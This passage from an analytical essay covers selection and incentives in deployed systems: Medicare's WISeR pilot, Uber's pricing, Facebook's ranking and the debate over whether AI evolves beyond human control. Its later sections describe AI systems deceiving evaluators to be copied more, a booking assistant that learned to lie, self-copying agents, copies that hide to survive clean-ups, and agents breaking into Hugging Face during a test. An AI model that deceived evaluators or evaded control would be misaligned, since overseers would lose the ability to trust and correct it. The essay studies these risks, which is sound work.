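The reduction would have to reach 18% before the careless contractor stopped gaining. But CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the pilot, and either would cost the careless contractor much more than $20,000.

CMS also says that a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Critics reply that a busy clinician may simply agree with the software, as TechTarget reports in *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. According to CMS, a company gets no payment for a refusal that a doctor or patient overturns, and at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. CMS argues that the company has a reason to get the first decision right because it also bears the cost of handling resubmissions.

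The agency's records show that the pilot's first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters in which CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, although the company had agreed to make initial decisions within three. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days for answers that had previously taken one to three, according to a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot.

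Delays during a rushed launch might have happened under any payment scheme. The denials are harder to interpret. EFF found in the records that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. One would expect a higher rate in WISeR, because CMS chose treatments it suspected doctors of overusing. But CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the rules.

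The best evidence of the pilot's effects is a research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states in the first six months, and the other treatments by 19.5%. Treatments that didn't yet need approval showed no significant change, which suggests that the reviews caused the fall.

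Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Refusing an injection that would have done nothing spared the patient a needle and saved public money, but refusing one that would have let him walk left him in pain. The contractor earns the same either way if the refusal stands. To find out which kind of refusal was more common, researchers would have to track the patients' pain and what other treatment they needed.

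GAO's decision in May 2026 didn't settle this either, because it was about procedure. It found that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress, and rejected the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's proposal to cut off the pilot's funding stalled. Hanson reported in November that WISeR was still running, under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December.

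### Uber's dynamic pricing

Ride-hailing apps allocate work to drivers. Uber's app determines which driver is offered each trip, what the passenger pays and what the driver receives. In Britain, Uber used to set fares by distance and time and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, and drivers no longer see what the passenger paid.

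European and British law lets people request the data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used such requests from 258 British drivers to collect records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and chose what to measure partly by asking drivers what worried them.

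| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, excluding that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare on the median trip | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjust for inflation, and don't deduct fuel, insurance or other vehicle costs. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The surplus is what Uber receives per hour of driving after paying the driver, before deducting its own costs. The earlier surplus figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, so if neither figure is adjusted for inflation, some of the 38% rise reflects general inflation.

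Before the study, an Uber spokesperson responded to reports that the company took very high shares of fares by saying that these did not hold when averaged over a week, and that Uber's share had "remained stable for many years". The study partly supports this, since Uber's mean share stayed at 25%, but that average can hide a large change. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £30.

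| | Uber's share of the £10 fare | Uber's share of the £30 fare | Average share | Uber receives | Driver receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 25% | 25% | 25% | £10 | £30 |
| Varying share | 10% | 40% | 25% | £13 | £27 |

Uber's average share is the same in both rows, but it takes more of the expensive trip, so it ends up with an extra £3. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in Uber's fares. It took a larger share of higher fares, and on some cheap trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. *FairFare* (2025) collected ride records from drivers in the United States and found an overall share of 30%.

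Waiting explains much of the difference between the two measures of pay. Uber pays drivers for driving to a passenger and carrying them, but not for waiting between jobs. Suppose that in one hour, passengers in a district need 60 hours of driving, for which Uber pays drivers £30 an hour. Drivers earn an average of £18 each if 100 are logged in, but £15 if 120 are. Uber pays £1,800 either way, and passengers get picked up faster with 120 drivers. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

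Drivers also told the researchers that pay had become unpredictable. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored far below 0 on 2023 trips. The new pay rules had made drivers' past experience much less useful for predicting pay. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay seems to have followed a new pattern that drivers could eventually learn.

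The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers in the study said Uber had also been recruiting. Passenger demand changed over the same period too. The 258 volunteers are a small fraction of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to share their data. The evidence about Uber's varying share is stronger, because the old system took the same percentage of every trip.

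### Changing the target or changing who gets paid

In these cases, the operator's income largely determines whether a better target would be enough.

| System | Who gained | Who lost | What would probably close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care by predicted cost | Healthier patients, more of them white | Sicker Black patients | Predicting illness as well as cost |
| Liver ranking | The sickest patients | Women, under the original formula | Correcting the formula |
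| nH Predict, if the allegations are true | The insurer | Patients whose care ended too early | Making wrong denials expensive for the insurer |
| WISeR | Contractors, and taxpayers if the care was wasteful | Patients who waited for or missed care they needed | Paying contractors for correct decisions |
| Uber's dynamic pricing | Uber and a minority of drivers | Most of the drivers in the study | Charging Uber for drivers' waiting time |

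WISeR's stated target, whether a request meets Medicare's rules, is sensible. A perfect model of those rules would help in clear cases, but in doubtful ones a contractor could still earn more by refusing the request. CMS could pay a flat fee per review, roughly as it does with its usual contractors, but a company would then have little reason to look hard for waste.

CMS might do better to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of approvals and refusals, without telling them what the company had decided, and to tie most of the company's pay to how often the doctors agreed with its decisions. CMS already audits the companies, but this change would make accuracy worth more to them than another refusal.

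For Uber, the most obvious change is to count waiting as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that working time includes time a driver spends logged in and available. If Uber had to pay £12 an hour for waiting, Friday night would cost it an extra £480 with 100 drivers and £720 with 120, so it would have a reason to keep fewer drivers idle.

Some drivers would then lose the freedom to log in whenever they like. In New York City, where minimum pay rules account for waiting time, Uber and Lyft responded in 2024 by locking drivers out of their apps during quiet periods. The lockouts protect the hourly pay of drivers who are already logged in, but they keep others from starting work.

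## When does selection, rather than design, decide what deployed systems do?

Uber decided to price each trip separately, and CMS wrote the formula for paying WISeR's contractors. These were deliberate designs, and we know whom to ask about them. A system's behaviour can also change without anyone deciding that it should, because a company keeps some versions and drops others for unrelated reasons. Often both processes shape the same system. A formula from biology can separate their effects if someone has counted the versions.

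### The Price equation

The formula, named after the geneticist George Price, describes how the average of any trait in a population changes from one generation to the next. The average can change because individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, or because the copies differ from their parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version equivalent to this one:

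Change in average z = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + average of [f × (z′ − z)] / f̄

Here z is the trait, f is the number of copies a variant leaves (its fitness), f̄ is the average of f, and z′ is the average trait among a variant's copies. Cov(f, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the average of f × z minus the product of the averages of f and z. It is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

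Suppose a company runs two variants of its video feed on equal numbers of phones. It scores each for harm by the share of viewers who say the next morning that they watched for longer than they wanted. The calm variant scores 0.2 and the gripping one 0.6. Over a month, the calm variant spreads to 1.1 times as many phones as before and the gripping one to 1.3 times as many. The average harm was 0.4 and the average growth is 1.2, so competition between the variants contributes

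[(1.1 × 0.2 + 1.3 × 0.6) / 2 − 1.2 × 0.4] / 1.2 = 0.02 / 1.2 ≈ 0.017

If nobody alters either variant, mean harm rises from 0.40 to about 0.417. If developers instead cut harm by 0.05 in every copy, the second term of the equation is −0.05 and mean harm falls to about 0.367.

Competition was increasing harm, but the developers were reducing it by more, so it fell from 0.40 to 0.367. A regulator who saw only that fall might conclude that competition was good for viewers. If the company moved those developers to other work, harm would rise again, from 0.40 to about 0.54 after ten months.

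It could never pass 0.6, however, because competition only changes the mix of existing variants. A feed worse than the gripping one would have to come from a new idea or further training. Meanwhile, the company's own figures would look healthy. When copying is exact, average growth rises each round by the variance of f divided by its mean, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, average growth rises from 1.2 to about 1.208.

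The equation tallies the change but doesn't explain why the gripping variant spread. That variant might simply load faster. Changes counted in the second term can also harm users, as they would if engineers added autoplay to every copy. And the first term can reflect human decisions too, such as a manager's choice of which variant to put on more phones.

### Experiments that keep the winner

Companies routinely test changes to their websites and apps in controlled experiments on random groups of users, and keep whichever version does better on some metric. This selects much more strongly than gradual competition does. If the two feeds start on equal numbers of phones and the company gives the gripping one to everybody, the gripping feed has a growth factor of 2 and the other has a growth factor of 0. Mean harm rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in one step.

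Most experiments test something smaller, such as the size of a button or how soon the next clip starts. Suppose a company tests 100 such changes in a year and keeps the 50 that raise viewing time. Each change also raises or lowers harm, which nobody measures, by 0.01.

| | Changes that raise harm | Changes that lower harm | Combined effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise viewing, so the company keeps them | 30 | 20 | +0.10 |
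| Don't raise viewing, so the company drops them | 20 | 30 | −0.10, had it kept them |

The engineers' ideas were harmless on the whole, since 50 raised harm and 50 lowered it. The feed still got worse by 0.10, because ideas that raised viewing were slightly more likely to be harmful. Selection, rather than design, therefore seems to have made the feed worse.

One can test for selection by asking what would have happened if the company had launched a random half of the changes. In the example, harm would on average have stayed the same. If the harm had come from design, with engineers trying to hook people, most of the 100 changes would have raised harm, and launching a random half would have raised it too.

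A company that measured harm in each experiment could keep only the 20 changes that raise viewing and lower harm, and harm would fall by 0.20. But it can measure viewing time within days, while lost sleep or a changed opinion may take months to show up. A higher metric can also go with less harm. In the French job-recommendation experiments, keeping the versions with the most applications would probably have served job seekers fairly well.

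### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially exchanges between friends and relatives. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began reporting on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook that year, had copied. According to the newspaper, the new scoring gave a like one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment 30. Facebook had presented the change as good for people's wellbeing, but the documents show that staff were also worried because users were commenting and sharing less.

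This much was ordinary design. Managers chose the objective and its weights, and they had reasons that they could state.

European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards more negative posts, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. This figure doesn't show which term of the Price equation the shift belongs in. Negative posts may have crowded out positive ones because the feed gave them more reach, which is selection among posts, or staff may have rewritten their posts on purpose, which belongs in the second term. The party's staff said they had shifted because of the algorithm, so much of the shift was probably deliberate.

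The clearest sign of selection is how Facebook treated proposed fixes. Staff suggested removing a part of the score that favoured posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health content. But a manager wrote in an April 2020 memo that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to apply the change broadly, and that the company wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions. Facebook could therefore reject a ranking that was better for users because it scored worse on that metric.

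Facebook's managers knew about the trade-off, so "selection" explains little here that "conflict of interest" doesn't. "Selection" is more useful for describing the many small changes whose side effects nobody examined, but the published documents don't include a record of those changes with a harm score for each.

A later change suggests that Facebook had for years ranked posts in a way that harmed users without keeping them more active. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had at first counted an angry-face reaction as worth five likes, and had cut its weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't fall.

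### Hendrycks's argument

A feed that keeps people up late is a modest problem compared with what Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to produce. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is about future AI agents that act with little supervision, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents vary, resemble the versions before them and spread at different rates, so natural selection can act on them.
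2. Competition among companies and states will weaken people's control over which agents spread.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it favours altruism are unlikely to hold for AI.
4. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, which will be catastrophic if they are also more capable than people.

Few dispute that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions. The claim about competition rests on a plausible story. A company whose AI has run its advertising well for a year has little reason to keep paying people to check the work, and a rival that stops checking sooner saves money. Hendrycks also appeals to the history of AI. Engineers could read the rules inside Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but companies have since moved to neural networks, which perform better and are much harder to inspect.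 This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, a company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's agent has more options, so it will generally do better and other companies will copy it. An agent could also spread by being hard to switch off, gaining resources or merely appearing useful.

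Whether breaking the law pays depends on the penalties. Suppose an agent gains £1,000 each time it breaks a rule and gets caught one time in 20. If the fine is £10,000, the agent gains £500 on average per violation, and companies that use such agents will grow. If the fine is £30,000, it loses £500 on average, and those companies will shrink. A legislature can therefore decide whether competition favours agents that break the law or agents that obey it by changing the fine.

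Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly, counting an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job as often behaving selfishly. A combine harvester is selfish by that standard, so widespread selfishness among machines might be no more alarming than mechanised farming. The alarming conclusion depends on agents that resist control, which requires a further argument.

Selection can also benefit users, as one of Hendrycks's own examples suggests. Internet Explorer came with Windows and had Microsoft's monopoly behind it, but it was slow and insecure, so people left it for browsers such as Chrome. Selection removed the worse product because users could tell the difference and could switch.

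### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's conditions to show that selection acts on AI, but dog breeding also satisfies those conditions. He then relies on lions and parasites, which evolved without a breeder, to show that selection produces selfishness.

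Breeding can have the opposite effect. People may put down a dog that bites or keep it from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich treat a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. These people also have some foresight and will try to weed out systems that deceive them or seek power.

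Boudry and Friederich analyse this using a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is most Darwinian when changes are small and undirected and traits pass only from parent to offspring. AI companies copy ideas from one another, redesign systems in large leaps and deliberately choose what to keep, so their systems evolve in a way that is only marginally Darwinian.

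Competition needn't undo this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and an airline that neglects it may not survive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures that led to costly settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft. It has far more uses, so it can go wrong in more ways, and engineers understand much less about how it works.

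This seems a good answer to the claim that market competition will by default produce AI agents with a drive to dominate, but it does less to address the concerns of people who use today's systems.

### When the breeder wants something else

A domesticated animal has the traits that its breeder wants, and these may be bad for everyone else. Boudry and Friederich make this point with fighting dogs and military AI, and say that "domesticated" shouldn't be equated with "safe".

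A pet's owner usually lives with the results of its breeding, but a feed's viewers don't choose its ranking model, and the person at the company who does choose it doesn't lose the sleep they lose. The comparison with airlines fails for the same reason, since a plane crash is obvious and drives passengers away from the airline. A feed that takes half an hour of sleep from each of a million teenagers may gain viewing time, and few of them will trace their tiredness to a ranking change. The patients in the nH Predict lawsuit had even less protection if their allegations are true, because the insurer saved money on each wrong denial and hardly anyone appealed.

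Boudry accepts that companies may breed AI for engagement and cause social harm, and compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes such harm to human intentions, such as making a profit, rather than to blind evolution. This explanation fits a company that knows what its product does, but it fits the 100 small experiments less well, because there the company intended only to raise viewing time and nobody knew about the harm.

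Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for an intermediate case, in which people changed a breed by keeping the animals they liked best, without planning the result. A breeder foresees changes in the trait she selects for, but may not foresee changes in the traits that come with it. The covariance in the Price equation is the same whether or not she knows about the relationship.

Domestication therefore matters mainly for the remedy. Because a company chooses what to select for, which no one does for a virus, a law can require the company to measure users' sleep or pay for the sleep they lose.

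### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment with nobody in charge. One example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody designed these programs to exploit one another, but parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

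Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding will keep AI under control for long. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which do not affect the farmer's control over which animals mate, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape their control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

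One argument for complete control is that partial control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading without permission, and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. Ignoring any new copies made in the meantime, two clean-ups would leave about 100 ordinary copies and 250 hidden ones.

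| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one clean-up | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| After two | 100 | 250 | 71% |

The clean-ups partly worked, since only 350 copies are left. But if those copies multiply again, most of their descendants will be good at hiding. This applies only if hiding is heritable and the copies can reproduce without help.

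Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (also published in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*), agrees that such a population would be hard to eliminate, but denies that present techniques are close to producing one. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the new versions join an archive of possible parents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He adds that chess programs have become vastly stronger over several decades without becoming harder to control.

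Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about models that anyone can download and modify. They think selection among these models looks more like ecology than husbandry. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that adopts the model may then select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at attack. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, and that thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the medieval varieties of crops. He adds that varied criteria make it less likely that all AI will end up with the same dangerous traits.

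He seems right about variety in general, but less so where the selectors share an incentive. Platforms that sell advertising all earn more when people stay longer, so their separate choices could push in the same direction. No single company would control the result, even though people made every choice. Breeder and ecosystem selection are probably best seen as two ends of a scale, with competing feeds somewhere between them.

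Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes them less likely to find rare but catastrophic faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing about genes. But software spreads much faster than dog breeds do, and a model that passes the test and then has ten million conversations a day will show the fault about 1,000 times a day.

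Müller and colleagues also cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, one without explicit prompting and the other by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They acknowledge that this ability to self-copy didn't evolve, but argue that it could allow an ecosystem to start. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the dispute is mostly about how urgent the danger is.

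Losing control of an AI system is also different from selection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the company Hugging Face, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack would be evidence of ecosystem selection only if escaped agents had left modified descendants and some kinds of descendant had then outnumbered others.

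### Earning copies by seeming useful

Selection can favour deception even while people decide which systems to copy. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. That allocation is its fitness. It has two parts:

Fitness = contribution of real capability + contribution of deceiving the evaluators

Suppose four assistants are equally common, two with a usefulness of 5 and two with a usefulness of 6. One assistant in each pair also misleads its evaluators into scoring it 2 points too high, so the four scores are 5, 7, 6 and 8. If people copy the assistants in proportion to these scores, the deceptive assistant with a usefulness of 5 gets more copies than the honest one with a usefulness of 6. If people could measure usefulness itself, the scores would be 5, 5, 6 and 6.

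| | Average usefulness | Average deception |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| After one round, copies by apparent usefulness | 5.54 | 1.15 |
| After one round, copies by real usefulness | 5.55 | 1.00 |

Usefulness rises in both cases, but deception rises only when it causes an assistant to be copied more. Evaluators would see their assistants improving either way and might not suspect anything.

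Harris proves that capability and deception, the two parts of fitness, both eventually reach the highest levels available. Suppose capability can contribute at most 6 points and deception at most 4. If selection drives total fitness to its maximum of 10, deception must contribute all 4, because capability can supply only 6.

The proof assumes that capability and deception are independent, so a system can have any combination of the two and passes them on separately. If misleading people took effort away from being useful, the outcome would depend on which earned more copies. The proof also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. Without locked copies or a similar safeguard, average fitness could fall forever, because a good system may design bad successors. Archiving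 old versions is a partial equivalent, since developers can go back to one if a new version disappoints.

Harris suggests allocating copies of AI systems by objective criteria, such as results on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though systems could still exploit flaws in the task. This may be good advice for a coding assistant, but it helps much less with a video feed, because viewing time is already an objective measure and does not account for viewers' sleep.

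If a company collects ratings from users and keeps the versions of a language model with the best ones, more of the later versions will be built from a version that misleads people into approving of it. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to lie from ratings of this kind. Boudry claims that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. That is true of a single conversation with a finished model, but not when user ratings decide which versions are kept.

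### Evidence from deployed systems

Much of this debate rests on analogies, proofs and simulations. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is one of the few cases from a widely used product. The update flattered users, as one would expect if selection rewards apparent usefulness. OpenAI then withdrew it, which fits the opposing view that these systems are domesticated.

| Claim | Evidence from deployed systems |
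|---|---|
| Operators reject less harmful versions that score worse on their metric | Yes, in Facebook's internal documents, though from one company |
| Many small experiments add up to harm that nobody intended | No published record of the versions kept and dropped |
| Competition makes AI agents selfish | None; Hendrycks relies on biology and on the history of AI |
| Developers select against unwanted traits | Some, such as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update |
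| Selection by human approval favours deception | Suggestive at most; GPT-4o flattered people, and its update included other changes |
| AI systems evolve without human control | None; the cited studies show self-copying, which Müller and colleagues say isn't yet evolution |

The gap about small experiments would be the easiest to fill, because companies probably already hold most of the data. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing how each version's instructions, memory, tools and reward models descend from earlier ones. They also want regulators to check whether a system can copy itself, pass on changes and face selection. They list engagement and market performance among the possible sources of selection.

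Their proposal is aimed at agents that might escape control, but the same records would help with an ordinary feed. A regulator could calculate both terms of the Price equation from the number of people each version served and a measure of how those people fared. As with investment funds, the records would have to include the versions the company dropped.

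## Can prices or human support keep selected systems useful to people?

Records of old versions would let a regulator see how selection has already changed a feed. It would be better still if selection favoured useful systems from the start, which might happen if buyers paid more for systems that serve them well, or if people gave those systems more help when something broke. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and in both models the outcome depends on how well people can tell a useful system from one that is mainly good at spreading.

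### A market that charged for length

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question. Every answer earned 100 units of money, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that used a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

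In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit. Agents ended up writing about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

Accuracy fell even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, so prompts that kept answers short also made them less accurate. Accuracy fell because it went together with longer, more expensive answers, which is the effect the covariance term in the Price equation describes. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without money, removing two agents at random each round. In that version accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewording alone can't explain the collapse. The agents can't have planned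 the collapse either, because nobody told them about the payments and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

Customers who checked the answers would soon have bought elsewhere. The market that penalised errors shows how well such checking can work, so it matters how closely buyers can check.

### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) studied this question for software that reproduces itself. A 2023 Marginal Revolution post with the same title quoted the abstract of an earlier draft, which reached the same bleak conclusion.

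In their economy, firms own machines that turn electricity into consumer goods or new machines. People decide how much electricity a machine gets, but its software controls how the output is divided. The software first makes a fixed number of new machines, installs a copy of itself in each, and uses any remaining capacity for consumer goods. Machines wear out after one round, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

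Suppose there are 100 units of electricity a round, and total output follows a simple rule:

Output = 4 × machines × electricity / (machines + electricity)

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, because an extra machine adds more to output than replacing it uses up only while there are fewer than 100. Each of the 100 machines makes one new machine and one consumer good per round. Software that divides its output this way is efficient, and since its copies do the same, the economy can continue this way indefinitely.

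Suppose a copying error produces a few rogue machines, which each make 1.1 new machines on average before switching to making consumer goods. Ely and Szentes call an outcome evolutionarily stable if a small number of altered machines can't outgrow the existing ones. They test whether the efficient outcome is stable under three assumptions about what buyers can see.

### If buyers can read the software

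In the most favourable case, buyers understand every machine's software perfectly, but nobody can change it. Machines with different software can then sell at different prices. Suppose a consumer good, a unit of electricity and an efficient machine each cost £1, and each machine uses one unit of electricity.

| | Efficient machine | Rogue machine priced at £1 | Rogue machine priced at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
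| Sales of consumer goods | £1.00 | £0.90 | £0.90 |
| Sales of new machines | £1.00 | £1.10 | £0 |
| Cost of machine and electricity | £2.00 | £2.00 | £1.00 |
| Owner's profit | £0 | £0 | −£0.10 |

If a rogue machine sells for the same price as any other, its owner breaks even like everyone else and has no reason to switch it off, so rogue machines spread. If nobody will pay for its copies, the owner loses 10p by running it. He would still lose money if he gave it less electricity, so he leaves it unplugged and it has no descendants.

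Ely and Szentes prove that prices like those in the last column keep the efficient outcome stable. However, equal prices also balance supply and demand, and the proof doesn't show that a market would settle on the prices that keep rogue machines out instead.

### If buyers see nothing

At the other extreme, buyers can't tell one machine from another, so all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The rogue machines multiply by 1.1 each round, while each efficient machine only replaces itself. As the number of machines rises, each one gets less electricity and makes less. Growth stops at 300 machines, and all 300 things they make each round are machines.

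Nothing is left for people, yet this outcome is stable. Each machine makes only one thing, so no software can get more than one copy out of it. A machine that made some consumer goods would leave less than one copy and die out, because buyers couldn't recognise it and so couldn't give it more electricity.

### If the readings are slightly wrong

Real buyers are somewhere in between, so the third case is the important one. Each machine comes with an imperfect reading of how many machines its maker produced. Suppose this reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely. An efficient maker produces one machine, so its reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and any reading above 1.1 must belong to a rogue. Suppose also that buyers are as harsh as possible and scrap every machine with a reading above 1.1.

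| Extra copies a rogue makes | Chance that the reading exceeds 1.1 | Average number of copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

A machine that overproduces by 5% dies out. One that overproduces by 1% gains ground, because a reading exposes it only if the error happens to be above 0.09, which is rare. If *d* is the extra share of copies, the number that survive is

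(1 + d) × (1 − 50d²) ≈ 1 + d − 50d²

The gain is proportional to *d*, while the penalty is proportional to its square. Reducing *d* to a tenth of its size reduces the gain to a tenth but the penalty to a hundredth. So however harshly buyers penalise deviation, the gain from a small enough deviation will exceed the penalty.

Ely and Szentes prove this for any smooth distribution of errors. A rogue that makes *h* machines leaves at least h × G surviving copies, where G is the probability that the reading doesn't expose it. As *h* rises above 1, h × G rises at first, because errors close to the maximum almost never happen and so G barely falls.

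A more precise meter narrows the gap but never closes it. If the largest error were 0.01, a rogue could still gain, though only by making less than 0.02% extra copies. The efficient outcome is therefore unstable unless buyers see perfectly. The model has no steady outcome between the two extremes, because the market balances only when each machine exactly replaces itself. The only stable outcome is the bottom row of the first table, in which people get nothing.

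### How far the result reaches

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. With the first meter, the most successful rogue gains about 0.5% a round, so it would take about 470 rounds to become ten times as common. With the more precise meter, it would take about 46,000 rounds, so better inspection greatly slows the rogue's spread.

The proof also assumes that errors become gradually less likely as they get larger. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a rogue that made 1% extra copies would be detected 5% of the time, and one that made 0.1% extra would be detected 0.5% of the time. If buyers scrapped the rogues they caught, both kinds would become less common, and the argument would fail.

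Buyers in the model see one reading for each machine. If lineage records let them see the readings for its whole line of ancestors, they could average them. The average of 400 readings from the first meter would typically be wrong by only 0.002, so a line that overproduced by 1% would stand out. Smaller deviations would take longer to find but would also spread more slowly.

The model also assumes that nobody can reinstall the software and that no government can order a recall, tax the machines or hold their makers liable. These two assumptions probably matter more. A real owner would wipe machines that made nothing he could use, and Boudry and Friederich argue that people still choose which systems to keep. In the model's worst outcome, firms earn zero profit whether or not they run the machines, so they have no financial reason to stop.

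The point about small deviations seems more likely than the prediction of zero consumption to apply to existing software. Viewers would soon abandon a feed that made them lose three hours of sleep, but they might not notice losing two minutes.

### Helpfulness as insurance

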